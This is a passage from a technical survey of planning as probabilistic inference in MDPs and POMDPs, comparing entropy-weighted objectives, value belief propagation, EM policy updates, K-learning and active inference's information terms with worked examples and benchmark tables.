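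In planning, we multiply each trajectory's weight by the policy's probability π(a | s) for every action in the trajectory, then find the policy that maximises the sum. This adds a term, E[ log π(a | s) ], to the identity for each step. For any given q, this term is largest when π(a | s) = q(a | s), and it then equals minus the entropy of the action given the state. This cancels the part of H(q) that comes from the agent's choices and leaves the part that comes from chance.

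The table gives all the entropy terms, where N is the number of actions. The last two columns show the results of each kind of inference on the running example with λ = 0.1. Dividing the logarithm by λ puts the values in units of reward.

| Inference | What it finds | Entropy term for each step | Value | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Total weight of all trajectories | H(next state and action, given state) | 23.6 | BRANCH |
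| Planning | Best policy | H(next state, given state and action) | 10.0 | BRANCH |
| Marginal MAP | Best plan | H(next state and action, given state) − H(action) | 6.2 | BRANCH |
| MAP | Trajectory with the largest weight | 0 | 6.0 | SAFE |
| Marginal, all plans equally likely beforehand | Average weight of a plan | H(next state and action, given state) − log N | 5.7 | BRANCH |

The first four values always come in this order, apart from ties. The last is never above marginal MAP, but it can be above or below MAP. Marginal inference exceeds planning because it also includes the entropy of the agent's actions. Marginal MAP's entropy term is lower than planning's by the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action depends on the state. Choosing l in L and r in R makes the mutual information log 2, so marginal MAP penalises the reaction that makes BRANCH worth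 taking.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also claim that the order holds for every q, as well as for the best values. This is false for MAP and marginal MAP, where their proof has a sign error. For example, if q matches two successive actions to the same coin toss, the marginal MAP entropy is −log 2, below the MAP entropy of zero. The best values are still ordered as claimed, because the largest of several positive weights can't exceed their sum.

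When the dynamics are deterministic, a q that departs from the true transitions has infinite energy. A plan can't rely on lucky outcomes or gain from reacting to random ones, so MAP, marginal MAP and planning all have the same value and the same best plans. The two marginal versions still differ from these three because they count every plan. But if success is all or nothing, even marginal inference chooses well, since any first action with a positive posterior probability begins at least one plan that succeeds.

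Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues expect decisions to be better when the value is closer to that of planning. This is plausible as a tendency, but the table shows exceptions. The top and bottom rows differ by a constant, so they always lead to the same choice, although one is far above the planning value and the other is below it. MAP is closer to the planning value than the bottom row is, but it chooses the wrong action. Marginal MAP gets BRANCH right here partly because λ happens to be large enough for it to value an even chance of 10 or 0 at 6.2, just above the sure 6.

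### Value iteration, and the risk that remains

If an MDP is small enough to list its states, one backward pass and one forward pass solve the planning problem exactly. The backward message is

m(s, t) = the maximum over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × exp( λR(s′) ) × m(s′, t + 1)

with m(s, n) = 1. The recursion for conditioning on success has a sum over actions where this one has a maximum. Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ turns m into the value function for exponential utility. The backward pass is therefore value iteration, which for a fixed horizon is the same as backward induction.

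In the running example with λ = 0.1, the messages are 1.82 in S, 2.72 in both L and R, and 1.64 in G. The agent chooses BRANCH, whose value is (log 2.72)/0.1, or 10. The forward pass then gives the probability of reaching each state under the chosen policy, which is ½ each for L and R.

Exact planning inference still seeks risk whenever λ is above zero. GAMBLE beats BRANCH if

0.1 × exp(20λ) + 0.9 > exp(10λ)

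With u = exp(10λ), this becomes (u − 1)(u − 9) > 0. The agent therefore switches to GAMBLE when u passes 9, at λ = (ln 9)/10, or about 0.22. As λ goes to zero, the agent has to accept the true transition probabilities, and the maximisation over q becomes the linear program over state-action frequencies, so the agent maximises expected reward.

The new entropy term stops the agent from valuing randomness in its own actions, and requiring q to keep the true transition probabilities stops it from treating favourable outcomes as more likely than they are. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* attributes both effects to the entropy term, stating that adding it makes the objective equivalent to expected reward. That equivalence holds only if q is also constrained in this way. Without the constraint, the agent takes GAMBLE when λ = 1.

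### Value belief propagation

Describing planning as inference is useful in practice because approximate inference methods can then be applied to planning problems too large to solve exactly. In a factored MDP, the state is made up of several variables, each of which depends on only a few variables from the previous step, called its parents. Such an MDP usually has too many states for value iteration to enumerate.

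Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues propose value belief propagation, which keeps a small table for each variable and its parents and passes messages between the tables. With ten actions and 50 binary variables, each with two parents, the tables together have about 4,000 entries per time step. The method adapts loopy belief propagation, a standard approximation for marginal inference, by changing the weights on the entropy terms.

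The tables agree wherever they share a variable, but there may be no joint distribution that fits them all, so the result is approximate. The messages may also fail to converge. With exactly the planning weights, the updates can break down, so the method mixes in a fraction ε of the marginal entropy and reduces ε from 1 to 0.01 as it runs. This is equivalent to soft planning with a policy temperature of α = ε/λ.

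A simpler version drops one correction from the approximation. It has no false optima to get stuck in, and its answer is never below the true value. When λ is zero, it is a linear program.

Many planners handle chance with a different shortcut, determinisation in hindsight. They draw all the chance outcomes in advance, find the best plan for each draw and average the results. This overestimates the expected reward the agent can achieve, because each plan relies on outcomes the agent won't know when it has to act. In the running example it gives 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, although no policy has an expected reward above 10. For λ = 1, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the upper limit from their simpler version is never higher than a comparable one based on hindsight.

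### Where the new method wins

The first experiment used 5,000 randomly generated factored MDPs with four time steps, yes-or-no variables and a single reward at the end. They were small enough to solve exactly, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues controlled how random the transitions were. When there was a lot of randomness, value belief propagation chose better actions than exact MAP, exact marginal MAP or exact marginal inference, even though it is an approximation. When there was little randomness, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better, because the agent then has hardly anything to react to. Their failure to account for reactions therefore matters little, while value belief propagation still makes approximation errors.

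In the second experiment, the knob task, value belief propagation earned 1 and SOGBOFA earned 0.33. Adding states and lengthening the horizon would make the gap arbitrarily large. The task was built to expose this weakness, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

The six competition domains that Wu and Khardon used are a better guide to that. Each has ten instances of increasing difficulty, and an episode lasts 40 steps. In the four domains that are close to deterministic, value belief propagation roughly matched the best existing methods. In the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, it clearly outperformed SOGBOFA. The linear-programming version did nearly as well as value belief propagation. None of the domains was as random as the synthetic problems in which value belief propagation beat every other method.

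These comparisons measure the quality of decisions, not speed. For each decision, value belief propagation could run up to 150,000 rounds of messages, while SOGBOFA made 500 gradient updates. The tests used λ = 0.3, with rewards scaled to a range of 1, because the messages often failed to converge when λ was zero. An agent with λ = 0.3 prefers an even chance of 1 or 0 to a certain 0.53. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the tests with λ = 0 and a soft policy, so this preference for risk probably mattered little.

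### Making the policy the unknown

Toussaint and Storkey reach expected reward without taking any limit, because they make the probability of a "yes" proportional to reward. Rewards can arrive at several steps, so they imagine that the run stops at a random time and that only the reward at that moment counts. If there are n steps, all equally likely as stopping times, and the rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

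P(yes; π) = (1/n) × the expected total reward under π

For discounted problems, the probability of stopping at time T is γᵀ(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Averaging over stopping times adds the rewards, so no exponential is needed.

Expectation maximisation then raises P(yes) in rounds, each of which ends by choosing the policy that makes the successful runs of the previous policy most probable. Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, derive the resulting update, which for a fixed horizon is

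new π(a | s, t) ∝ old π(a | s, t) × Q(s, a, t)

where Q is the expected reward from taking a and then following the old policy. This is success conditioning again. When repeated conditioning moved the running example from random actions to 99% BRANCH in ten rounds, it was performing exactly these updates.

*Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems* (2012) bases the method on a distribution in which each path's probability is multiplied by its reward. The KL divergence from this distribution can't be negative, which gives a lower bound on the expected reward. Each round of the method raises that bound, so the expected reward never falls.

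But it may stop rising too early. The update multiplies old probabilities, so an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, and every deterministic policy is a fixed point, however bad. *Anytime Planning for Decentralized POMDPs using Expectation Maximization* (2012) applies the method to teams of agents that each see only part of the situation. It warns that the method may miss the best policy, though in the experiments it almost always came close to the leading solver.

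Adding a constant to every reward slows the method, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. Once the agent in the running example chooses correctly in L and R, each round multiplies the odds of BRANCH against SAFE by 10/6, so even odds become 100 to 1 after about nine rounds. If every final reward were 100 higher, the factor would be 110/106 and the same change would take about 124 rounds.

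A greedy version avoids both problems by giving all the probability to the action with the highest Q. Toussaint and colleagues point out that, with exact calculations, this is policy iteration.

Inference also produces the probability of visiting each state on a successful run. Toussaint and Storkey used these probabilities in a 100 × 100 maze with unreliable moves. Their planner ignored states that the agent could not reach in time or from which it could not reach the goal, and needed far fewer evaluations of the transition probabilities than value iteration or ordinary policy iteration. They caution against overstating this advantage, since one could add similar pruning to the other methods. The policies from all three methods agreed in the states that the agent had a real chance of visiting.

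With approximate inference, the method is no longer policy iteration and may lose its guarantee. Wu and Khardon tested a version for plans with a mean-field approximation, which treats all the variables as independent. Across the competition domains, three rounds of updates did not do significantly better than a single inference pass. In some domains, the planner improved when they stopped updating the beliefs about the states.

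### A distribution over policies

Tolpin also treats the policy as the unknown, but keeps a distribution over deterministic policies instead of looking for the best one. Each policy has a probability proportional to exp(J), where J is its expected total reward. Because rewards are averaged over chance outcomes before the exponential is applied, a risky policy is no more probable than a safe one with the same expected reward, and the most probable policy is one that maximises expected reward. The probability of taking action a in state s is the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution would choose a there.

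With a single decision, this gives the same probabilities as soft planning with α = 1. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0. Their weights are exp(0.5) and 1, so the agent takes the first action 62% of the time. With optimality variables, the figure is 65%. Both methods rank the actions correctly, as they always do when the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. But if the second action always gave 0.55, it would have the higher expected reward. The agent would still take the first action 52% of the time with optimality variables, compared with 49% with the other two methods.

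Inference over policies no longer matches soft planning when the agent can return to a state. In Tolpin's second example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives no reward and returns the agent to the same state with probability ρ, or else ends the episode. The two deterministic policies have values 1 and 0, so the first action has probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, whatever ρ is.

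In soft planning, returning gives the agent another chance at the reward and another bonus for choosing randomly. The value V of the state satisfies

V = log( exp(ρV) + e )

With ρ = ½, the agent takes the rewarded action only 55% of the time, and with ρ = 0.9 only 22%. An agent that draws a policy from the distribution takes the same action every time it visits a state, whereas an agent following a soft policy draws an action again on each visit.

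This commitment disappears in practice, because Tolpin's agent draws a new action at every step. That is a different procedure, and in the example with ρ = ½ it happens to raise the probability of collecting the reward from 73% to 84%.

Another weakness of the distribution is that it can favour the wrong first action when good behaviour requires the right choice in many different states. In the running example it gives BRANCH 93.1%, slightly less than the 96.4% from soft planning. Now suppose again that BRANCH leads to one of 100 equally likely states, each with a different correct action, and that there are 100 actions in every state after the first decision. Only policies that are right in all 100 states earn the full 10, and far more policies are wrong in almost all of them. Together, the policies that start with BRANCH have as much weight as if BRANCH were worth about 0.1. SAFE gets 98%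 of the probability and BRANCH 0.3%, even though the most probable single policies all start with BRANCH.

Larger rewards correct this, but BRANCH overtakes SAFE only when the rewards are multiplied by about 115. For soft planning, a factor of 1.15 is enough. The soft policy chooses separately in each state, so it incurs a penalty for precision only in the state it reaches, while the distribution over policies incurs that penalty in all 100 states.

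For larger problems, Tolpin approximates the distribution with variational sequential Monte Carlo, which simulates ten runs at once, copies the ones with high rewards, and trains a neural network to propose actions. All ten runs share the same chance outcomes so that a run can't get a high weight through luck alone. In a small slippery grid where the direct route passes a swamp, the version without shared outcomes often took that route, while the version with them mostly moved away from the swamp first.

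The main comparison was with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for learning a soft policy, with α set to 1:

| Task | Policy distribution | Soft Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack, average return | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| Triangle Tireworld 1, success rate | 47% | 58% |
| Triangle Tireworld 10, success rate | 22% | 28% |
| Academic Advising 1, average return | −65.3 | −48.6 |
| Academic Advising 2, average return | −98.5 | −106.7 |
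| Academic Advising 3, average return | −86.7 | −84.4 |

In Triangle Tireworld, the agent drives towards a goal and may get a flat tyre, and in Academic Advising, it chooses courses that a student may fail. Neither method consistently outperforms the other, and Tolpin does not claim that one does, since the methods have different objectives.

Reward scale had opposite effects in the two domains. In blackjack, multiplying the rewards by 100 before training raised the policy distribution's average return from −0.19 to −0.12, closer to the optimal −0.06, as one would expect. In Triangle Tireworld, dividing the rewards by 5 raised the success rate on the first instance from 47% to 57%. With exact inference, larger rewards can only raise the average return of policies drawn from the distribution, so the Tireworld result points to a failure of the approximation. Larger rewards make the distribution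 more sharply peaked, and therefore harder for the algorithm to find.

### Inference or optimisation

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prefer to call Toussaint and Storkey's method planning as learning. Inference normally works out the unknown variables of a given model, whereas expectation maximisation changes the model's parameters, which here are the policy. *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) lists it among the optimisation procedures. The equivalence with policy iteration supports this view, because in a small MDP the probabilistic terms are new names for evaluating a policy and improving it.

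However, much the same objection applies to planning inference. Its model contains no policy, but it still finds its answer by maximising over policies, and in a small MDP it is value iteration. Maximising doesn't stop a method from being inference, since MAP inference also maximises, and variational inference in general turns inference into optimisation. Calling it inference is also useful in practice, because value belief propagation came from changing the entropy weights in an existing inference algorithm, which would have been hard to think of starting from backward induction.

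The order of a method's operations is more informative than its label. Marginal inference only sums, and MAP only maximises. Marginal MAP sums over all the states for each plan and then picks the best plan. Like backward induction, planning alternates between maximising over each action once the current state is known and averaging over the next state, which lets the agent react to the state it reaches.

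Tolpin's method has a better claim to be called inference in one respect, since its result is a distribution over an unknown. But the model contains no evidence, only a weight for each policy, and it is not obvious what the agent is uncertain about. If the agent knows its rewards and transition probabilities, it can find the best policies by backward induction. Tolpin answers that the distribution expresses uncertainty about preferences, and that a small difference in return represents a weak preference. As with the soft policy, this interpretation suits an observer who is unsure what someone else wants better than an agent that knows its own rewards. If such an agent takes the most probable policy instead of sampling one, finding that policy is ordinary reward maximisation.

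## Hidden states and unknown dynamics

So far the agent has seen its state and known the transition probabilities. If it can't see its state or doesn't know the probabilities, it can learn as it goes, and an action can be worth taking for what it reveals. A reward-maximising agent does seek information if it plans with the right kind of state, although Nuijten and colleagues write that the classical objective of maximising expected reward does not naturally accommodate information-seeking. Active inference builds it into its objective.

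### Beliefs as states

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent does not see the state s. After each step it receives an observation o with probability P(o | s), and its belief b is the posterior over states given everything it has done and observed. If it takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation. Beliefs are therefore the states of an ordinary MDP, and backward induction applies to them:

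V\*(b, t) = the maximum over a of Σ P(o | b, a) × [ R(b′) + V\*(b′, t + 1) ]

Here the sum runs over observations, and R(b′) is the average reward under the new belief.

Suppose that in the running example the agent can't see whether BRANCH has led to L or R. If it believes it is in L with probability b, then l is worth 10b and r is worth 10(1 − b), and the value of its belief is the larger of the two. With no further evidence, b is ½ and BRANCH is worth 5, so the agent should choose SAFE. If the agent has a sensor that is right with probability p, it can follow the sensor and earn 10p on average, so BRANCH is better than SAFE if p is greater than 0.6.

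The recursion adds no reward for information itself. A reading raises expected reward only if it might change what the agent does, so even a perfect reading has no value after SAFE. A free reading can't lower expected reward, because the agent could ignore it.

Planning is difficult because the number of beliefs the agent might hold can grow exponentially with the number of steps. After t steps, there can be up to (actions × observations)ᵗ possible beliefs, which is about a million after ten steps with two actions and two observations. In the 1987 paper that showed MDPs to be P-complete, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers think no efficient algorithm exists for such problems.

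So planners take shortcuts, and two of them matter for the experiments below. One is to hold the belief fixed while planning, so that the agent ignores the possibility of reacting to later readings. The other is Q-MDP, which Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, uses as a baseline. It computes the value of each action as if the state were visible and averages these values over the current belief. As Kouw explains, this assumes that uncertainty will resolve at no cost, so the agent sees no reason to look for information. The two shortcuts err in opposite directions about the value of BRANCH:

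| Sensor after BRANCH | Exact belief planning | Belief held fixed | Q-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Right 90% of the time | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Always right | 10 | 5 | 10 |

SAFE is worth 6 throughout. Holding the belief fixed leads to the wrong choice when there is a good sensor, and Q-MDP leads to the wrong choice when there is none.

### Ambiguity and Proposition 18

When states are hidden, active inference adds a second term to expected free energy:

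G(plan) = D( Q(states | plan) ‖ C ) + E[ H( P(o | s) ) ]

The new term, ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observations given the states. It makes the agent prefer states in which it can predict what it will observe. A sensor that is right 90% of the time has an ambiguity of 0.33, while one that gives random readings has an ambiguity of 0.69.

A sensor can have low ambiguity without being informative, though. For example, a broken sensor that always reads "left" has zero ambiguity. If one version of BRANCH had this sensor and an otherwise identical version had the 90% one, the version with the broken sensor would score better under this formula, even though the 90% sensor is worth 9 to an agent that uses its readings. The problem goes away if the preferences concern observations instead of states, as in Kouw's version. The entropy terms then add up to the mutual information between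 observations and what the agent doesn't know, which is 0 for the broken sensor and 0.37 for the 90% one.

Proposition 18 of Da Costa and colleagues extends their result about plans to POMDPs. If the transition probabilities are known and inference about the states is exact, then as β goes to infinity, any plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. Among plans tied on reward, the agent picks the one that maximises the entropy of future states minus ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues say that this makes observations as informative as possible about states, but the broken sensor is a counterexample.

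The proposition is about fixed sequences of actions, so it doesn't show that the agent makes good use of later observations. An agent that takes SAFE satisfies the proposition even when a perfect sensor makes BRANCH the better choice.

Da Costa and colleagues also state, without a separate proof, that the recursive scheme maximises reward in POMDPs over any finite horizon. The argument used for visible states supports this. Compared with backward induction on beliefs, each step adds at most (log m)/β for the entropy of the states and subtracts at most (log k)/β for ambiguity, where m is the number of states and k the number of observations. The agent therefore picks a reward-maximising action at time t whenever

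β × (the gap between the best action and the next best) > (n − t) × (log m + log k)

Exact inference means that the agent's belief is the true posterior. The update rule above achieves this in small problems. In large problems, agents usually restrict beliefs to a simpler form, which can discard important information. Suppose an agent knows that two switches are in the same position but not which one. If it can hold only independent beliefs about them, it will assign a 50% probability to their being in different positions. Da Costa and colleagues note that the published version of the recursive scheme does not generally perform exact inference, so how well it maximises reward depends on the approximation.

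### Unknown dynamics

An agent that doesn't know its transition probabilities or rewards can treat them as a hidden, unchanging part of the state. Its belief then covers both where it is and which model of the world is true. This is the Bayes-adaptive problem, and backward induction on these beliefs gives the best balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu give a simple example in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. An agent chooses one of N actions in each of L episodes. Action 1 always pays 1, and actions 3 to N pay slightly less. Action 2 pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. If the good case has probability p, trying action 2 once and then keeping whichever action is better has an expected total of

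2pL + (1 − p)(L − 3)

An agent that never tries the uncertain option earns L over L episodes. Trying it is better when p(L + 3) is greater than 3, which for p = ½ means more than three episodes. Over ten episodes, an agent that tries it expects 13.5 instead of 10. The agent explores without an exploration bonus because the calculation includes what it will do after it learns the result.

In larger problems the tree of possible actions, observations and updated beliefs grows exponentially, so researchers look for approximations. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that the usual form of control as inference is a poor approximation because it replaces the unknown rewards with their averages. When p is ½, action 2 has an average reward of 0. With 100 actions and a policy temperature of α = 1, the soft policy picks action 2 about once in 270 episodes, and at α = 0.1 about once in 2.2 million. But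 the probability that action 2 is best is ½, so the method's "posterior" over optimal actions bears little relation to what the agent should believe.

This criticism of the averaging is fair, but averaging would do just as much harm in backward induction. An agent that ran backward induction on the average rewards would never try action 2. The soft policy sometimes tries it by chance, but random exploration is slow. If the only reward lies behind 20 correct choices between two actions, random choices will find it about once in a million episodes. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) repeats the criticism and warns that such agents can need exponential time even on small problems.

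One solution is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model from its posterior at the start of each episode and acts optimally for that model. In the example, it tries action 2 half the time until it learns which model is correct. Its average regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the model, is 2, compared with 1.5 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

K-learning, the repair that O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend, stays closer to control as inference. It keeps the soft policy but replaces the average reward of an action with

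α log E[ exp( reward/α ) ]

where the average runs over the models the agent still considers possible. With 100 actions, the probability of trying action 2 is now 1.4% at α = 1 and 99% at α = 0.1. This is the exponential that made the trajectory posterior too optimistic about GAMBLE, applied to a different kind of uncertainty. A lucky outcome of GAMBLE says nothing about the next attempt. If action 2 turns out to be good, it stays good in every later episode, and if it is bad the agent pays for its optimism only once.

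VAPOR, the method in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, instead approximates the posterior probability that each state-action pair is optimal. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026), both methods add a term for the agent's uncertainty, and their regret, averaged over the prior, grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

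### Corrections for planning and for information

Active inference has its own term for unknown dynamics, called novelty, which is the information the agent expects an observation to provide about the unknown parameters θ. Tossing a coin that is known to be fair has an ambiguity of 0.69 nats and no novelty. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent doesn't know which, the toss has no ambiguity and a novelty of 0.69 nats.

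*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* separates the parts of the objective that make inference into planning from those that make the agent look for information. It starts from the free energy that ordinary inference minimises and adds entropies at each step:

| Method | Entropy terms added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | None | Conditions on success |
| Reward-only planning | + H(action, given state) | Removes the reward for random actions |
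| Risk-minimising planning | The above, − H(next state, given state and action) | Favours unpredictable next states |
| Full active inference | The above, + 2H(observation, given state and θ) − H(observation, given state) | Penalises ambiguity and rewards novelty |

The method minimises the total, so terms with a plus sign are penalties. In the last row, one of the two copies of H(observation, given state and θ) is the ambiguity. The other copy and the final term together equal minus the novelty.

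The paper tests these methods on three small grid worlds with unknown layouts, for 1,000 episodes each. In **Frozen Lake**, the agent has to cross a slippery 4 × 4 grid with two hidden holes. It gets noisy readings of where the holes are, and can use one step for a scan that makes all later readings almost perfect. In **RockSample**, each of three rocks is equally likely to be good or bad. The agent gets a reward of 2 for taking a good rock, −3 for taking a bad one, and 1 for leaving the grid. It can also check a rock, more reliably from nearby. In **Wumpus World**, the agent has to find gold while avoiding four pits and a monster, and a scan improves its readings for only one step.

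| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Reward-only planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full active inference | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method does well on Frozen Lake because it accounts for ambiguity, which a scan permanently reduces. In RockSample, a check gives only one reading, so its only benefit is novelty. Only the full method checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good rocks.

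### What the reward-only planner could not do

These differences are large, but the reward-only planner was not maximising reward over everything the agent could have done. Its policy chooses actions based on the agent's position, and its belief about the layout stays fixed while it plans, so it can't evaluate a plan like "check the rock, then take it only if the reading is good". The middle column of the sensor table shows this case, where BRANCH is worth 5 however good the sensor is.

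In RockSample, taking an unchecked rock is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5 on average, so an agent that can't plan to act on the result of a check should go straight to the exit and earn 1, as all the baselines did. An agent standing on a rock gets a perfect reading, so checking first and taking only good rocks is worth ½ × 2 = 1 per rock on average. With three rocks and the exit, the total is 4. No agent can average more than this, even if it knows in advance which rocks are good, and the score of 4.01 matches this maximum within sampling error.

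Backward induction on beliefs would find the same behaviour without a novelty term, given enough steps. A 2004 paper by Smith and Simmons on a belief-based planner introduced RockSample, but the 2026 experiments did not include such a planner. The other two tasks have no such simple ceiling, but their baselines had the same restriction. The gap is therefore evidence against a particular approximation to reward maximisation.

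The full method also keeps the agent's belief fixed during planning. The agent checks rocks because novelty gives checking a value of its own. It updates its belief only after seeing the reading, and then finds that the rock is worth taking. This takes much less computation than planning over all possible beliefs, but novelty doesn't depend on the size of the reward. If a good rock gave a reward of 0.2 instead of 2, a perfect check would be worth only 0.1 in reward, but its novelty would still be 0.69.

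In Kouw's experiments, agents sometimes sought too much information and sometimes too little. In one experiment, the agent could visit a cue that showed which goal had the reward, or probe a gate that led to an unknown place. For the first 29 trials it probed the gate every time and then guessed, picking the right goal 34% of the time. Once it had learned how the gate worked, it went to the cue and always picked the right goal. An agent that already knew how the gate worked went straight to the cue from the first trial, so the first agent had gained nothing by learning about the gate.

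In another of Kouw's tasks, the cue lay off the path to either goal. The standard active inference agent never visited the cue and reached the right goal in 45% of trials. Its preferences made the wrong goal no worse than waiting, so it preferred to guess immediately. After Kouw made the wrong goal worse than waiting, the agent always visited the cue and chose correctly in all but one of 200 trials. It did so while planning only six steps ahead, although reaching the cue and then the goal took about twelve. A belief-based planner that looked far enough ahead would visit the cue to maximise reward, since a guess succeeds only half the time.

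### How fast the bonus shrinks

An agent that learns over many episodes needs to value information less over time, at the right rate. Kandemir and Çelikok compare how regret grows with the number of episodes, K, for active inference and for algorithms whose exploration bonuses measure how wrong the estimated value of an action might be. The average loss per episode goes to zero if regret grows in proportion to √K, but not if it grows in proportion to K.

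After N visits to a state-action pair, the information gain that serves as the agent's exploration bonus shrinks like 1/N, but the error in the pair's estimated value shrinks only like 1/√N. Between 100 and 10,000 visits, the error falls by a factor of 10 and the bonus by a factor of 100. A few unlucky outcomes can therefore lower the best action's estimated value by more than the bonus adds. The agent then switches to another action and never returns to correct the estimate. Kandemir and Çelikok construct an MDP with four states, two actions and two steps in which this happens to a greedy agent with probability at least 1/24, which is enough to make its expected regret linear.

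They also find two other causes of linear regret. An agent that samples actions from a soft policy with a fixed preference scale β keeps taking bad actions at a steady rate. The bonus for unpredictable states never shrinks, so in some problems it causes linear regret even when the agent knows all the transition probabilities and rewards.

In a known MDP, a large β solves the last of these problems, but it also weakens the incentive to explore. Dividing expected free energy by β gives information a weight of 1/β relative to reward. For the greedy agent to keep its regret near √K in the worst case, β would have to shrink at least as fast as 1/√K, so no fixed β works for every K.

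Their correction takes the square root of the information gain. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far a change of belief can move an expected value:

change in expected value ≤ (range of values) × √( KL divergence / 2 )

Information gain is the average of this divergence, so the likely error is at most the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of values and a logarithmic factor. The full bonus also has a second, smaller term. With this bonus and greedy choices, regret grows like √K up to logarithmic factors.

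The correction brings no advantage when the rewards are fixed. The bound is larger than that of Bayes-UCBVI, one of the value-based algorithms, by a factor of up to the square root of the number of possible next states. This is because information gain accounts for errors in all the transition probabilities, while Bayes-UCBVI accounts only for those that affect its value estimate.

This extra coverage helps if the rewards can change in response to what the agent has learned. Kandemir and Çelikok consider an opponent who sees the agent's data and then picks the rewards for the next episode. Bayes-UCBVI's regret can then grow almost linearly, while a version of the corrected agent still achieves √K regret. Older algorithms whose bonuses don't depend on the rewards also handle this case, so the advantage isn't specific to active inference.

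### Learned world models

These bounds describe the worst case over many episodes in problems with a modest number of states. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries instead give an agent only ten episodes to learn a neural network model of a continuous system. The four tasks are standard control problems, such as swinging a pendulum upright, with a reward only near the goal. The table gives the share of the tenth episode that each agent spent at the goal, averaged over ten runs. PETS is a standard planner with a learned model, here given an exploration bonus tuned separately for each task.

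| Task | Full agent | Without information terms | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

The mountain car result is weak evidence, since random actions do almost as well. On the pendulum and the acrobot, the agent needed the information terms to find the goal. Without them, every plan it could simulate had the same reward until it had found the goal, so it had no basis for choosing among them and stayed near the start. On the cart-pole, random movements often swing the pole upright, so the agent found the goal without trying to explore.

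As in the grid worlds, the agent without information terms holds its belief about the model fixed while it plans, so it can't account for how exploring would improve its later plans. An exact Bayes-adaptive planner could, if it looked far enough ahead, but nobody knows how to run one with a neural network model, so the information terms are a practical substitute here.

The balance between reward and information still has to be weighted, now through the scale of the preferences. One scale worked for all four tasks, and on the three tasks where Nuijten and de Vries varied it, the agent also succeeded with a scale ten times smaller. They expect the best scale to change in larger problems, because the information terms grow with the number of dimensions and the preferences don't. The planner also counts the information available in a region once for every step it plans to spend there, although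 a second visit would yield much less information than the first.
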